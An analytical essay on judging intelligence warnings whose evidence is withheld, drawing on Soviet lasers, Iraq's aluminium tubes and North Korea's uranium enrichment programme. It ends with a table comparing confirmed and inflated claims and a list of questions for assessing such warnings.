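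Only 1 to 2 kilowatts reached the larger laser's final mirrors, in a beam less than 30 centimetres wide. By a rough calculation, at that laser's wavelength the beam would be about 40 metres across when it reached a satellite 500 kilometres up, and would deliver, on average, less than 1% as much power per square metre as sunlight. It might have disturbed a sensitive infrared detector pointed straight at it, so the claim that Soviet lasers could "interfere" with satellites was not absurd. But it could hardly have damaged the satellite itself. The visitors estimated that this would take a laser 1,000 times more powerful.

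Pentagon analysts watched the visitors' videotape and did not change their estimate. A spokesman said the tape "just confirms what we have been saying for four years now" and that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says*, 1989). The Pentagon did not explain how the tape confirmed this. It was also asking for $94.5 million that year to develop similar weapons, citing the Soviet threat.

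Critics of the visit had better arguments. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said the group had seen only part of a much larger military effort. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, pointed out that the visit took place two years after it was proposed, so the Soviets could have removed anything they wanted to hide. The hosts also supplied most of the power figures. But the visitors could see for themselves that the mirrors were uncooled and hung in open air inside the building, which would have made them unsuitable for a very powerful beam. To hide a weapon there, the Soviets would have had to replace much of the optical system as well as the laser.

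The Soviet Union had wanted laser weapons. The visitors saw a large, empty underground room that their hosts said was built around 1970 for a high-powered laser, a plan later abandoned. In May 1987 the Soviets launched Polyus, an 80-ton spacecraft that Benford describes as a test of a laser battle station. The historian Asif Siddiqi, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, called the project behind it "a real space weapons program". American officials were right about Soviet ambitions, but they inflated the threat from the lasers at Sary Shagan.

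### The tubes Iraq tried to buy

As late as December 2000, US agencies thought that Iraq had taken no major steps to restart its nuclear weapons programme. They began to change their minds in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that can enrich uranium for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre Iraqi artillery rocket.

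The rocket explanation fitted the evidence very well. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* reports that the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, and that Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in that rocket. At least 14 other countries used the alloy in rockets. Yet the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. The CIA's analysts then became more confident in their view because the army's experts seemed to agree with them.

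The tubes suited centrifuges much less well. Everyone accepted that Iraq could make centrifuges from them, but they were narrower than ideal, and the Energy Department thought their walls were too thick. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, more than any country with a secret programme had ever run. An order that large makes more sense for rockets, which an army uses up in large numbers.

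The CIA replied reasonably to part of this, arguing that Iraq would build what it could, and that the only centrifuges Iraq had built without much foreign help were old designs with aluminium rotors. The Energy Department answered that one of the designs the CIA had in mind had never worked beyond a pilot plant. Tests of whether the tubes could withstand spinning at high speed did not settle the dispute. The CIA's contractors first seemed to find the tubes too weak, then issued a correction after the agency questioned their method. The Energy Department did not accept the corrected results.

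Other arguments that the tubes were for centrifuges were weaker. The CIA and DIA thought Iraq's demand for very precise manufacturing pointed to a nuclear use. But the requirements were looser than those for Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and the tubes would have needed so much reworking before use in centrifuges that the precision would have been wasted. The October 2002 estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 each for tubes without the strict requirements.

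In that estimate, the CIA, the DIA and two agencies that specialise in intercepted signals and satellite images favoured the view that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau favoured rockets, and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed with them. But only the State Department's bureau disputed the broader conclusion that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The Energy Department accepted it on other evidence, including reports of uranium purchases from Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. Its representative denied any political pressure, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme.

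The centrifuge claim was inflated. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no sign of a centrifuge programme using the tubes and concluded that rockets were the best explanation. The strict specifications fitted this explanation poorly, because Iraq had previously used less precise tubes in the rocket and, shortly before the war, was accepting lower-quality ones made domestically. The investigators attributed the specifications largely to engineers who feared their superiors and wanted to look effective. They also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and was using them in its rocket programme.

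### What "could be" proves

The CIA told policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' most likely use but agreed that the tubes could be used for centrifuges. That agreement led many analysts to treat the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. It was reasonable to ask first whether the tubes could be used for centrifuges, since a negative answer would have ruled out that theory. But the agencies' agreement showed only that the theory was possible, as the Soviet welding process had done for Keegan's.

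An analyst learns more by asking how much better the tubes fitted one purpose than the other. Suppose the analyst initially thought centrifuges and rockets equally likely. Suppose also that tubes meant for rockets had a 90% chance of matching the declared rocket exactly, and tubes meant for centrifuges had a 10% chance. The match would then reduce the probability of centrifuges from 50% to 10%.

Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not that was true, so its explanation deserved little weight. The army's experts instead counted it as evidence of guilt, calling it "a poorly disguised cover story". The CIA suggested that Iraq might have taken the story from press reports of the agencies' disagreement. But Iraq had declared the rocket's alloy about five years before the agencies learned of the purchase, so it could hardly have invented that part in response. Once analysts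 treated Iraq's denial and the facts supporting it as further signs of concealment, almost nothing Iraq could say or show would count in its favour.

The analysts' defence is that earlier doubters had missed real programmes. US agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, and in 2002 they feared another surprise. Keegan's supporters argued similarly. *Beam Weapon Reversal*, another column on Schlafly's website, dismissed the CIA's doubts partly because the agency had done badly on the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

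Past failures of this kind justify giving a hidden programme higher initial odds and searching harder for it, but they do not make ambiguous equipment better evidence. Fear of another surprise should have made the CIA want more information about the tubes. One of its officers suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket from which Iraq had probably copied the Nasser 81. The agency refused in early September 2002, on the ground that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

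## North Korea's hidden uranium enrichment

North Korea also tried to buy large numbers of aluminium tubes in the early 2000s, and US officials again concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. In October 2002 they accused the country of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. After the search of Iraq turned up no hidden arsenal, many people doubted the North Korean charge too, and in 2007 US intelligence officials admitted they had become less sure of it. In November 2010, North Korea showed an American scientist a hall full of centrifuges.

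A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and the promise of two power reactors. International inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze from November 1994 to December 2002, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). Uranium enrichment offered North Korea a second route to a bomb, using buildings the inspectors were not monitoring.

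### The charge and the withheld evidence

In early October 2002, James Kelly, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, met North Korean officials and accused their country of having a secret uranium enrichment programme. Kerr (2002), in *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, reported Kelly's statement that a senior North Korean diplomat had admitted it. North Korea later denied having one, and a former senior US official said that the admission was less clear in the transcript than in the retelling. Nobody has reported that the North Koreans admitted to building a large plant.

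The CIA made that further claim in November, in a short fact sheet for Congress called *Nuclear Weapons*. The agency said it had "recently learned" that North Korea was constructing a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps as soon as mid-decade. It gave two sentences of evidence, which said that North Korea had begun seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001 and had obtained equipment suitable for feeding uranium into centrifuges and drawing it off.

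More of the evidence became public over the next few years. The Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* (2007) describes how US agencies became more certain. In June 2002 they increasingly believed that North Korea was at least researching enrichment. In July they learned that it had sharply increased its purchases of centrifuge components, and by September they had concluded that it had started a production programme.

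They also knew about A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear official who sold centrifuge technology to several countries. Pakistan's president acknowledged in 2006 that Khan's network had given North Korea 12 to 20 complete centrifuges, along with designs and components. This was good independent evidence that a programme existed, because it came from the supplier's side and Pakistan had little to gain by admitting it. But that many centrifuges are only enough to get started. A former State Department official thought that North Korea had probably imported components for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, though perhaps not every part it needed.

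The case for a large plant therefore depended mostly on purchases. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, interviewed American and Asian officials about the alleged plant over four years. *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* (Albright, 2007) reports that their most important evidence was North Korea's attempts, some of them successful, to buy thousands of aluminium tubes from Germany and Russia. An analyst could reasonably infer from the tubes that North Korea wanted thousands of centrifuges. But to infer that it was building a plant, and when the plant would be ready, analysts had to make assumptions about parts nobody had seen it buy and skills nobody knew it had. US officials could not say where the plant was, and five years later they still did not know where the programme was based, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

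### What the accusation set off

After the October meeting, the United States persuaded the consortium that supplied North Korea's fuel oil to stop deliveries, although North Korea had indicated that it wanted to negotiate. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its plutonium reactor. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2003) cites a CIA assessment that North Korea could produce five or six weapons by mid-2003, beyond the one or two it might already have. North Korea tested a plutonium bomb in October 2006.

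The United States had thus lost a monitored freeze on plutonium over a uranium plant that, even by the CIA's estimate, would not be fully working for several years. In a 2007 newspaper report, *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*, Senator Jack Reed blamed the decision for a fourfold increase in North Korea's nuclear weapons. He said it would matter if officials had been "mixing up North Korea's ambitions with their accomplishments".

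The estimate was one of several causes. North Korea had secretly bought centrifuges, and it responded to the loss of its oil by expelling inspectors. A former head of the State Department's Korea office said some American officials wanted to base policy on worst-case assumptions about everything, regardless of enrichment. Still, a warning of several bombs a year by mid-decade left much less time for bargaining than a warning about a research project would have.

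### Lower confidence after Iraq

Officials were giving contradictory accounts by 2004. That April, one said the uranium programme would be operational by 2007 and could supply up to six weapons a year, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons*. In November, another told USA Today that the CIA was "not certain there even is" an enrichment plant.

Reed asked about the evidence at a Senate hearing in February 2007. Joseph DeTrani, the senior US intelligence official for North Korea, replied that the agencies had judged with high confidence that North Korea was acquiring what it needed for a production-scale programme, and that they now believed "at the mid-confidence level" that the programme still existed (KPBS, 2007). A few days later he explained that the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had pursued enrichment in the past.

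This was a smaller retreat than it sounded, and it had grounds besides embarrassment over Iraq. A State Department official had said in November 2006 that North Korea had largely stopped its purchases, which could mean that it had given up or that it had learned to make the parts itself.

Albright argued that the North Korean estimate should cause concern simply because US agencies had produced it in the same period as their estimates of Iraq's weapons. He thought that a large plant probably did not exist and perhaps never had. He suggested that North Korea might have bought the tubes and stored them, bought them for another country, or begun to build a plant and stopped. But he accepted that Khan had supplied a small programme, and he noted an important difference from Iraq, where the tubes had matched a rocket. The North Korean tubes matched the outer casing of the P-2, a centrifuge that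 Khan was known to have supplied.

Press coverage missed some of these distinctions. A Reuters article based on Albright's views called it a "questionable charge" that North Korea had a covert enrichment programme at all, although his paper disputed only the claim that the programme was large. The blog One Free Korea pressed him on this point in *Some Questions for David Albright (Which He Won't Answer)* (2007). American newspapers ran indignant editorials suggesting that the government might have fitted the facts to its policy, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007).

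### Traces on the tubes

Later that year North Korea gave the United States a small sample of smelted aluminium tubing to show that it had bought the tubes for conventional purposes. North Korea said the tubes were for artillery, according to Fox News' *North Korean Tubes Found to Be Contaminated With Uranium Traces*. American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on the sample. Kessler, in *Uranium found on North Korean tubes*, reported that senior officials had kept the finding to themselves because they feared exposing intelligence methods and complicating the negotiations.

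The uranium on the tubes might have come from North Korea's own enrichment or rubbed off the centrifuges Pakistan had supplied. Inspectors had found enriched uranium in Iran in 2003 and eventually traced it to Pakistani equipment. Either explanation undermined North Korea's denials, since the tubes must have been near enrichment equipment or material from it, but the uranium did not show that North Korea had a working plant.

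The agencies then disagreed over a single particle. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency judged one particle to be about three and a half years old, too young to have arrived with the Pakistani machines. The Energy Department called the particle an outlier and did not think it ruled out contamination. The dating method measures the elements into which uranium slowly decays, and a small particle only a few years old contains very few of those atoms. Independent experts thought that dating such a particle would be "extremely difficult or even impossible". In January 2009 the outgoing national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, said publicly that "some in the intelligence community" were increasingly worried about continuing enrichment. The public could not judge this concern because nobody had released the particle's size or the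 margin of error.

### Hecker's visit

North Korea announced in September 2009 that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. Few experts took this to mean it had a large plant. On 8 October 2010, according to UPI (2010), Albright and Paul Brannan reported that North Korea seemed to have at least a pilot plant, but that they had found no evidence it had bought enough for 3,000 centrifuges.

Five weeks later North Korea invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to Yongbyon with two Stanford colleagues. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he had expected a few small groups of centrifuges but saw more than a thousand in two long halls, with a control room that would have fitted into a modern American factory. The chief engineer said that there were 2,000 centrifuges in six linked groups, and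 that they were making low-enriched uranium for a power reactor. On each of Hecker's six earlier trips to the country, officials had denied any enrichment work. Now they reminded him that they had announced their plans in 2009 and that "no one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker".

Hecker was a far better witness than anyone the US agencies had cited in 2002. He was an expert, he saw the plant himself, and he had doubted that one of this size existed. But his hosts hurried him through the building, and he could not confirm that the centrifuges were running or what they were producing. He calculated that if the claimed capacity was right, North Korea could rearrange the machines to make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year.

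This could not have been the plant that the CIA warned about in 2002. Hecker had been inside the building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel, and the engineer said that conversion began in April 2009. In Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis argued that the United States had reacted to the possibility of a large plant as if the plant already existed, that this helped to destroy the 1994 agreement, and that North Korea then built one.

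Lewis's argument may be too simple, because North Korea had probably learned to run centrifuges elsewhere first. It said it had fitted out the Yongbyon halls in 18 months, whereas Iran had taken about 20 years to reach a similar scale. Hecker worried most that another plant of equal or greater size existed elsewhere. DeTrani (2013) testified to the Senate that the US assessed Yongbyon and other undisclosed facilities to be for making weapons material.

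### Kangson and the missing years

The leading candidate for an earlier plant is a large walled building at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) published its location, which Lewis and his colleagues had worked out from satellite images. A picture from April 2002 shows the main hall under construction, seven months before the CIA said North Korea was building a plant.

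A US intelligence source told The Diplomat that the United States first noticed the construction in 2007 and did not suspect a nuclear purpose until 2010. If so, the building is weaker confirmation of the CIA's 2002 estimate than it appears, because the CIA did not have it in mind at the time. The estimate may have been right about a plant that the CIA had not found.

Albright also partly changed his mind. *Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright 2018, using another spelling of Kangson) counts purchases in 2002 and 2003 sufficient for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. He now read them as a sign that North Korea had built an early production-scale plant, perhaps two, but he remained unsure that Kangson was one of them. The first report had come from a defector who worked near the building, not inside it. The building also seemed to have two storeys, which would be odd for a country's first centrifuge plant,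 and he could not find the cooling units that centrifuges need in summer.

38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that the site was probably a workshop for centrifuge parts. A plant of that size at full capacity should have needed 40 to 60 deliveries or removals of uranium cylinders a year, and the governments monitoring the site had reported none.

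In September 2024 North Korea largely settled the question of what Kangson does now, when its state media published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, among centrifuges. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) matched the photographs to Kangson with the help of satellite images. In August 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had written only that the site shared features with the known plant. *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) noted that the agency's head referred to the "Kangson enrichment plant" in June 2025.

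In June 2026 Kim visited another new plant. The IAEA identified it as a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with cascades on both floors, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Kangson's two-storey layout is therefore weaker evidence against enrichment there than it seemed, though North Korea may not have been able to build such a plant in 2002.

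The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group VERTIC that the three plants have more than eleven times the capacity the engineer claimed to Hecker. In November 2026 the IAEA reported another extension to the original Yongbyon plant, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

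North Korea chose when to show its centrifuges, and it now has reason to exaggerate its nuclear strength. According to an article in the CIA's own journal, outsiders mostly know "what they want us to know" about the programme. The satellite images are a partial check on this, since they show the buildings under construction before North Korea publicised them. But the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

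The programme's existence and military purpose are confirmed. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that North Korea now openly connects the plants to its nuclear arsenal. The scale and timing that the CIA gave in 2002 remain unproven. Lewis thought that Kangson might have been running by early 2003, because its roof was free of snow, and Albright's simplest reading was that it was completed in about 2005. But a snow-free roof shows only that something inside was giving off heat, and Albright also said that North Korea might have converted the building to enrichment later. No public evidence shows how much uranium, if any, North Korea enriched before 2009.

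### Over-correction

The intelligence failure over Iraq was a good reason to re-examine the North Korean estimate, because the same agencies had drawn a similar inference from similar purchases and been wrong. But it was not evidence about what North Korea had bought, and it did not weaken the evidence from Khan's network, which did not depend on those agencies' judgement. Readers who dismissed the whole charge were therefore also rejecting its well-supported part.

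The sceptics also relied too much on the lack of new evidence. Suppose someone in 2004 thought there was a 50% chance that a large hidden plant existed, and a 20% chance that US agencies would find it within three years if it did. Three years without a discovery should have lowered the first estimate only to about 44%. The real chance of detection is unknown but was probably low. Outsiders did not notice the plant that Hecker saw, although it stood in the middle of the country's most closely watched nuclear site.

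Albright's stronger argument was that a large plant would have required North Korea to import many specialised parts, and that nobody had seen it do so. This was a fair test as long as North Korea could not make the parts itself. In 2010 its engineers told Hecker that they had made everything in North Korea. He could not verify that, but he admitted that outsiders knew little about what North Korean factories could produce.

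Giving the uranium programme less attention had one benefit. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security argued in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* that North Korea would probably not have disabled its plutonium plants in 2007 and 2008 if the other governments had raised their suspicions about enrichment in the talks. Diplomats could have made that bargain even if they believed the enrichment programme was real.

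## What separates the confirmed claims from the inflated ones

US agencies reasoned from purchases by both Iraq and North Korea. They were wrong about Iraq and right that North Korea had an enrichment programme, so the type of evidence alone does not show whether a warning is true. No other single feature does either, but a few together separate the confirmed claims from the inflated ones fairly well. In the comparison below, corroboration counts only if it existed when the warning was made or soon afterwards, because nobody judging the warning at the time could have used later evidence.

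| Case | Main source | Independent corroboration | Institutional incentives | Political pressure | Later check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet lead in missiles (the "missile gap"), 1960 | Inference from partial evidence | Little | US Air Force wanted more missiles | Strong, in an election year | Satellite images | Inflated |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Refugees, then aerial photographs | Strong: the photographs | Analysts had predicted no missiles | Mixed | Soviet withdrawal of the missiles | Confirmed |
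| Beam weapon at Semipalatinsk, 1977 | Inference from satellite images | None that excluded other uses | Air Force intelligence had championed the idea | Top officials sceptical | Visit in 1992 | Inflated |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1980 | Émigrés' second-hand reports | Partial: satellite images | Agencies already suspected the site | Suited Washington | Field study, 1992–93 | Confirmed |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Refugees and one laboratory | Weak: most other laboratories found no toxin | Officials wanted "maximum impact" | Strong | US field team, 1983–86 | Toxin charge inflated; other chemical use unresolved |
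| Lasers at Sary Shagan, 1980s | Inference, with details withheld | None made public | Pentagon wanted similar weapons | Suited Washington | Visit in 1989 | Inflated |
| Chemical weapons plant at Rabta, Libya, 1980s | Inference from images and purchases | Evidence from foreign suppliers | Agencies were watching Libya closely | Suited Washington | Libya's own later declaration | Confirmed |
| Soviet germ weapons programme, 1990 | Pasechnik, an insider | Site visits, then a second defector | Agencies had missed most of it | Against the claim | Internal Soviet papers | Confirmed; missile warheads unproven |
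| Novichok, 1991–92 | Mirzayanov, an insider | A former colleague; the prosecution | Source lost by speaking | Against the claim | Salisbury samples, 2018 | Confirmed |
| Hussein Kamel on Iraq's weapons, 1995 | An insider | Little at the time | Defector needed protection | Against his full account | Search of Iraq after 2003 | His account confirmed; the public version inflated |
| Al-Shifa factory, 1998 | One soil sample | None | Officials had a strike to defend | Strong after the strike | Soil never retested | Unresolved |
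| Iraq's mobile laboratories, 2000–03 | Curveball, unvetted | False: three bad sources | Fear of missing another programme | Strong by 2002 | Search of Iraq after 2003 | Inflated |
| Iraq's aluminium tubes, 2001–03 | Inference from purchases | None; the tubes matched a rocket | Fear of missing another programme | Strong by 2002 | Search of Iraq after 2003 | Inflated |
| North Korean enrichment, 2002 | Inference from purchases | Khan's supplies | Fear of missing another programme | Suited critics of the 1994 agreement | Hecker's visit, 2010 | Existence confirmed; scale and timing unproven |
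| Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | Satellite images | Agencies cautious after Iraq | Mixed | Samples from the bombed site | Confirmed |

### Insiders and samples

People claimed to be eyewitnesses in four of the eight confirmed cases and two of the six inflated ones, a difference too small to be much use. Access that others had verified is a better sign that a claim is true. Pasechnik, Mirzayanov and Kamel had held the positions they described, and the core of what each reported was true. The nearest counterexample is the Lao pilot in the yellow rain affair, who had fired the rockets but only guessed at what was in them. Alibek, too, could describe plans for germ-carrying missiles but had not seen a warhead.

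Even good testimony from an insider helps only if people hear it accurately. Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. The political scientist Robert Jervis notes in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the public heard the opposite, which was largely why many outsiders believed Iraq had the weapons. He could not work out who had spread the false version or why nobody corrected it.

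Laboratory samples appear in cases with all three verdicts, even though they look more objective than testimony. Several laboratories agreed on the Salisbury samples, whereas the findings on yellow rain and al-Shifa depended mostly or wholly on a single laboratory. A sample is therefore only as reliable as its controls, and even the best one establishes only a narrow fact, such as which poison someone used.

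### Purchases and missing parts

Analysts had evidence besides the tubes that North Korea was pursuing centrifuges. It had also obtained equipment for feeding uranium into them, and it was a known customer of a centrifuge supplier. In Iraq, Jervis points out, there was no evidence that the government was seeking centrifuge components other than the tubes. There were also no signs of the safety measures that germ factories on trucks would have needed. He faults the agencies for never asking what other evidence they should have seen if their theory was right.

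Missing evidence can mislead too. Jervis mentions that Albania's chemical weapons went undetected. But US agencies made a major effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world and gave the negative answers almost no weight. The way they asked may also have produced false reports of weapons. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers to look for information on Iraq's weapons, an instruction that encourages sources to supply some. British intelligence avoided this in the Second World War by wording its questions about a suspected German weapon so that agents could not tell what it expected to hear.

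Equipment is also weak evidence of skill. Vogel's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, argues that assessments of germ weapons concentrate on materials and published knowledge and neglect tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people cannot fully write down. In one of her examples, a laboratory built a polio virus from commercially available materials in 2002. The materials were fairly easy to buy, but the work succeeded only after the scientists mastered a step that depended on practised judgement. Others who had the written method and the materials but lacked that skill failed to repeat the work.

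Vogel's argument gives good reason to doubt estimates of scale based on procurement, such as the CIA's 2002 forecast of a North Korean plant. It does not always support scepticism, since outsiders also underestimated what North Korean engineers had learned to do. She wrote before anyone could ask an AI model for help with a difficult step, so her examples are a less certain guide to what a novice can do now.

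### Incentives and political pressure

Institutional incentives do little to distinguish confirmed claims from inflated ones, because almost every organisation that gave a warning stood to gain from it. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, cites two historians who found that US Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of Soviet forces than other agencies did. The Air Force needed the figures to justify its missiles and bombers, and it promoted analysts who supplied them. Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues more generally that a few organised interests gain a great deal from an exaggerated threat, while everyone else shares the burden and has little reason to object.

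An agency's wish to protect its reputation can have the same effect. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, later the US defence secretary, criticised the agencies for assuming that other countries could not adapt equipment bought for a different purpose. Jervis thinks this criticism made them too ready to conclude that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges. But the same agencies had similar motives when they assessed North Korea, which did have a programme.

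Political pressure is a better guide to whether a claim was true, though it too has exceptions. It ran against the Soviet germ weapons claim, which was true, and in favour of the claims about Iraq, which were false. But the charges against Libya and North Korea suited Washington and were right that the programmes existed. The president and the defence secretary had publicly rejected Keegan's claim about a beam weapon, and that claim was false.

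Rovner argues that leaders interfere with intelligence only when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and a group whose support they need is threatening to withhold it. Outsiders can often see whether these conditions hold. When they do, leaders are tempted to use intelligence to win the argument, because their audience assumes that intelligence agencies know more than they can reveal. In 1964 President Johnson could ignore unwelcome estimates on Vietnam because neither condition held. By 1967 both did. When the CIA estimated that the enemy might have twice as many fighters as the military thought, the White House pressed it to accept the lower figure, so political pressure can lead agencies to understate a threat as well as exaggerate it.

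The theory accounted for every episode Rovner studied, although it predicted the wrong kind of pressure in one. It also fits Britain and the United States equally well over Iraq, even though American agencies keep more distance from politicians. Rovner's later essay *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) describes how British officials used secrecy to make up for thin evidence in their 2002 dossier on Iraq. One press official wrote, "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better."

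Scholars disagree about how much pressure mattered over Iraq. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) blames senior officials for choosing the most useful assessments and says that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. That goes too far, because the WMD Commission's later account of Curveball revealed serious errors inside the agencies.

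Jervis takes almost the opposite view. He notes that the intelligence services of countries opposed to the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, and that US agencies resisted strong pressure to link Saddam Hussein to al-Qaeda. In a reply quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, he argued that if pressure explained the assessments, they would have moved towards what the administration wanted, and they never did on terrorism. This is good evidence of the analysts' integrity, but it doesn't show that pressure had no effect on the weapons estimates. Analysts doubted the al-Qaeda link but already half believed in the weapons, and people probably give way more easily on something they half believe. An Energy Department analyst, quoted in Slate, said the department's position on Iraq's nuclear programme "made sense politically but not substantively".

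Jervis accepts that there was pressure "late in the day", when UN inspectors had returned to Iraq and found nothing, yet the agencies did not reconsider. The journalist Thomas Powers replied in The New York Review of Books that this "is when politicization counts". Rovner dates the pressure from the summer of 2002. He notes that the new upper estimate of 500 tons of chemical agent was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war, not on fresh information. All three accept that politics made the agencies less willing to reconsider. Jervis also found that the agencies' judgements on Iraq were more accurate when they contradicted the administration's policy, though he said this might be a coincidence.

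Kaufmann's definition of threat inflation can be applied without knowing how a case turned out, so it is useful even to readers who reject his verdict on the agencies. He lists four signs: claims more extreme than disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case assertions on several unrelated questions, double standards in judging evidence, and circular reasoning. The first is hard to apply when disinterested experts cannot see the evidence. The second also needs care, because a government that makes one banned weapon is more likely to be making another. Outsiders can often spot circular reasoning, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as proof of his weapons and the weapons as proof of his intentions.

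### The combination that works best

The most reliable warnings had an insider whose access others had established, corroboration from checks that could have failed, and limits stated by the people making the claim. The Soviet germ weapons and Novichok cases had all three, and none of the inflated cases did. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. An insider's uncorroborated story may go beyond what the insider knew. Without an insider, as in North Korea, analysts may know that a programme exists but not how large it is. Stated limits show which part of the claim the evidence supports.

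The main difference between the confirmed claims and the inflated ones is corroboration. Seven of the eight confirmed claims had at least some at the time, whereas the inflated ones had none that survived scrutiny. Evidence corroborates a claim only if it would probably have come out differently were the claim false. The hydrogen that Keegan's team predicted at Semipalatinsk did not meet this standard.

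The corroboration must also come from a source independent of the original claim. Scott Ritter, a UN inspector, said he told Ahmad Chalabi, the head of the Iraqi National Congress, in 1998 that he suspected Iraq had mobile laboratories. In Secrecy News, Leitenberg raised the possibility that Chalabi might have passed this suspicion to Curveball, whose testimony then reached Washington. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had coached Curveball. Still, an inspector's suspicion could easily come back as an informant's report without anyone recognising it.

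Two US estimates of Iraq's nuclear work show the value of stating the limits of the evidence. The earlier one did so and was much closer to the truth. In October 1997 the agencies judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make material for a bomb. According to the *Case Study*, they added that they had "no firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted the work and could not tell whether that period had begun. By October 2002 most of them were calling the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq had restarted it.

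Six of the eight confirmed claims lacked at least one of the three elements, so a warning without all three may still be true. The combination is more useful for identifying claims that deserve belief than for exposing false ones. It also comes from the same few cases it explains, and the cases that were settled may not be typical.

### Eight questions for an undisclosed warning

The following questions apply to a warning from any organisation that withholds its evidence, including an AI developer. The suggested changes in the odds are rough judgements, because fifteen cases are too few to measure them. Two answers that depend on the same fact should count as one.

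1. Did the source take part in the work, and has someone else established this? Pasechnik had run an institute that inspectors could visit, whereas nobody had checked Curveball's job. Established access might triple the odds of what the insider saw. Access that is only claimed should barely change them.

2. Would the supporting evidence have looked different if the claim were false? At Sverdlovsk the victims might have been scattered across the city, but they lay downwind of the compound. Passing such a test can multiply the odds by five or ten, and failing it should cut them sharply. Evidence that fits both explanations, like Keegan's hydrogen, should leave them unchanged.

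3. Do the supporting sources have separate origins? Repeated reports from Curveball looked like confirmation and were worth no more than one. Two unconnected sources who agree on a specific, unlikely detail can be as convincing as a good test.

4. If there is a sample, have a second laboratory and clean controls given the expected results? With both, as at Salisbury, a sample can nearly settle what a substance is. Without them it deserves much less weight: the Minnesota blood and urine results on yellow rain, taken at face value, did not even double the odds.

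5. Does the evidence show that the danger exists, or only that it could? Evidence of mere possibility, as with Iraq's tubes, should barely move the odds. If a thorough search has failed to find something the claim requires, the odds might fall by half.

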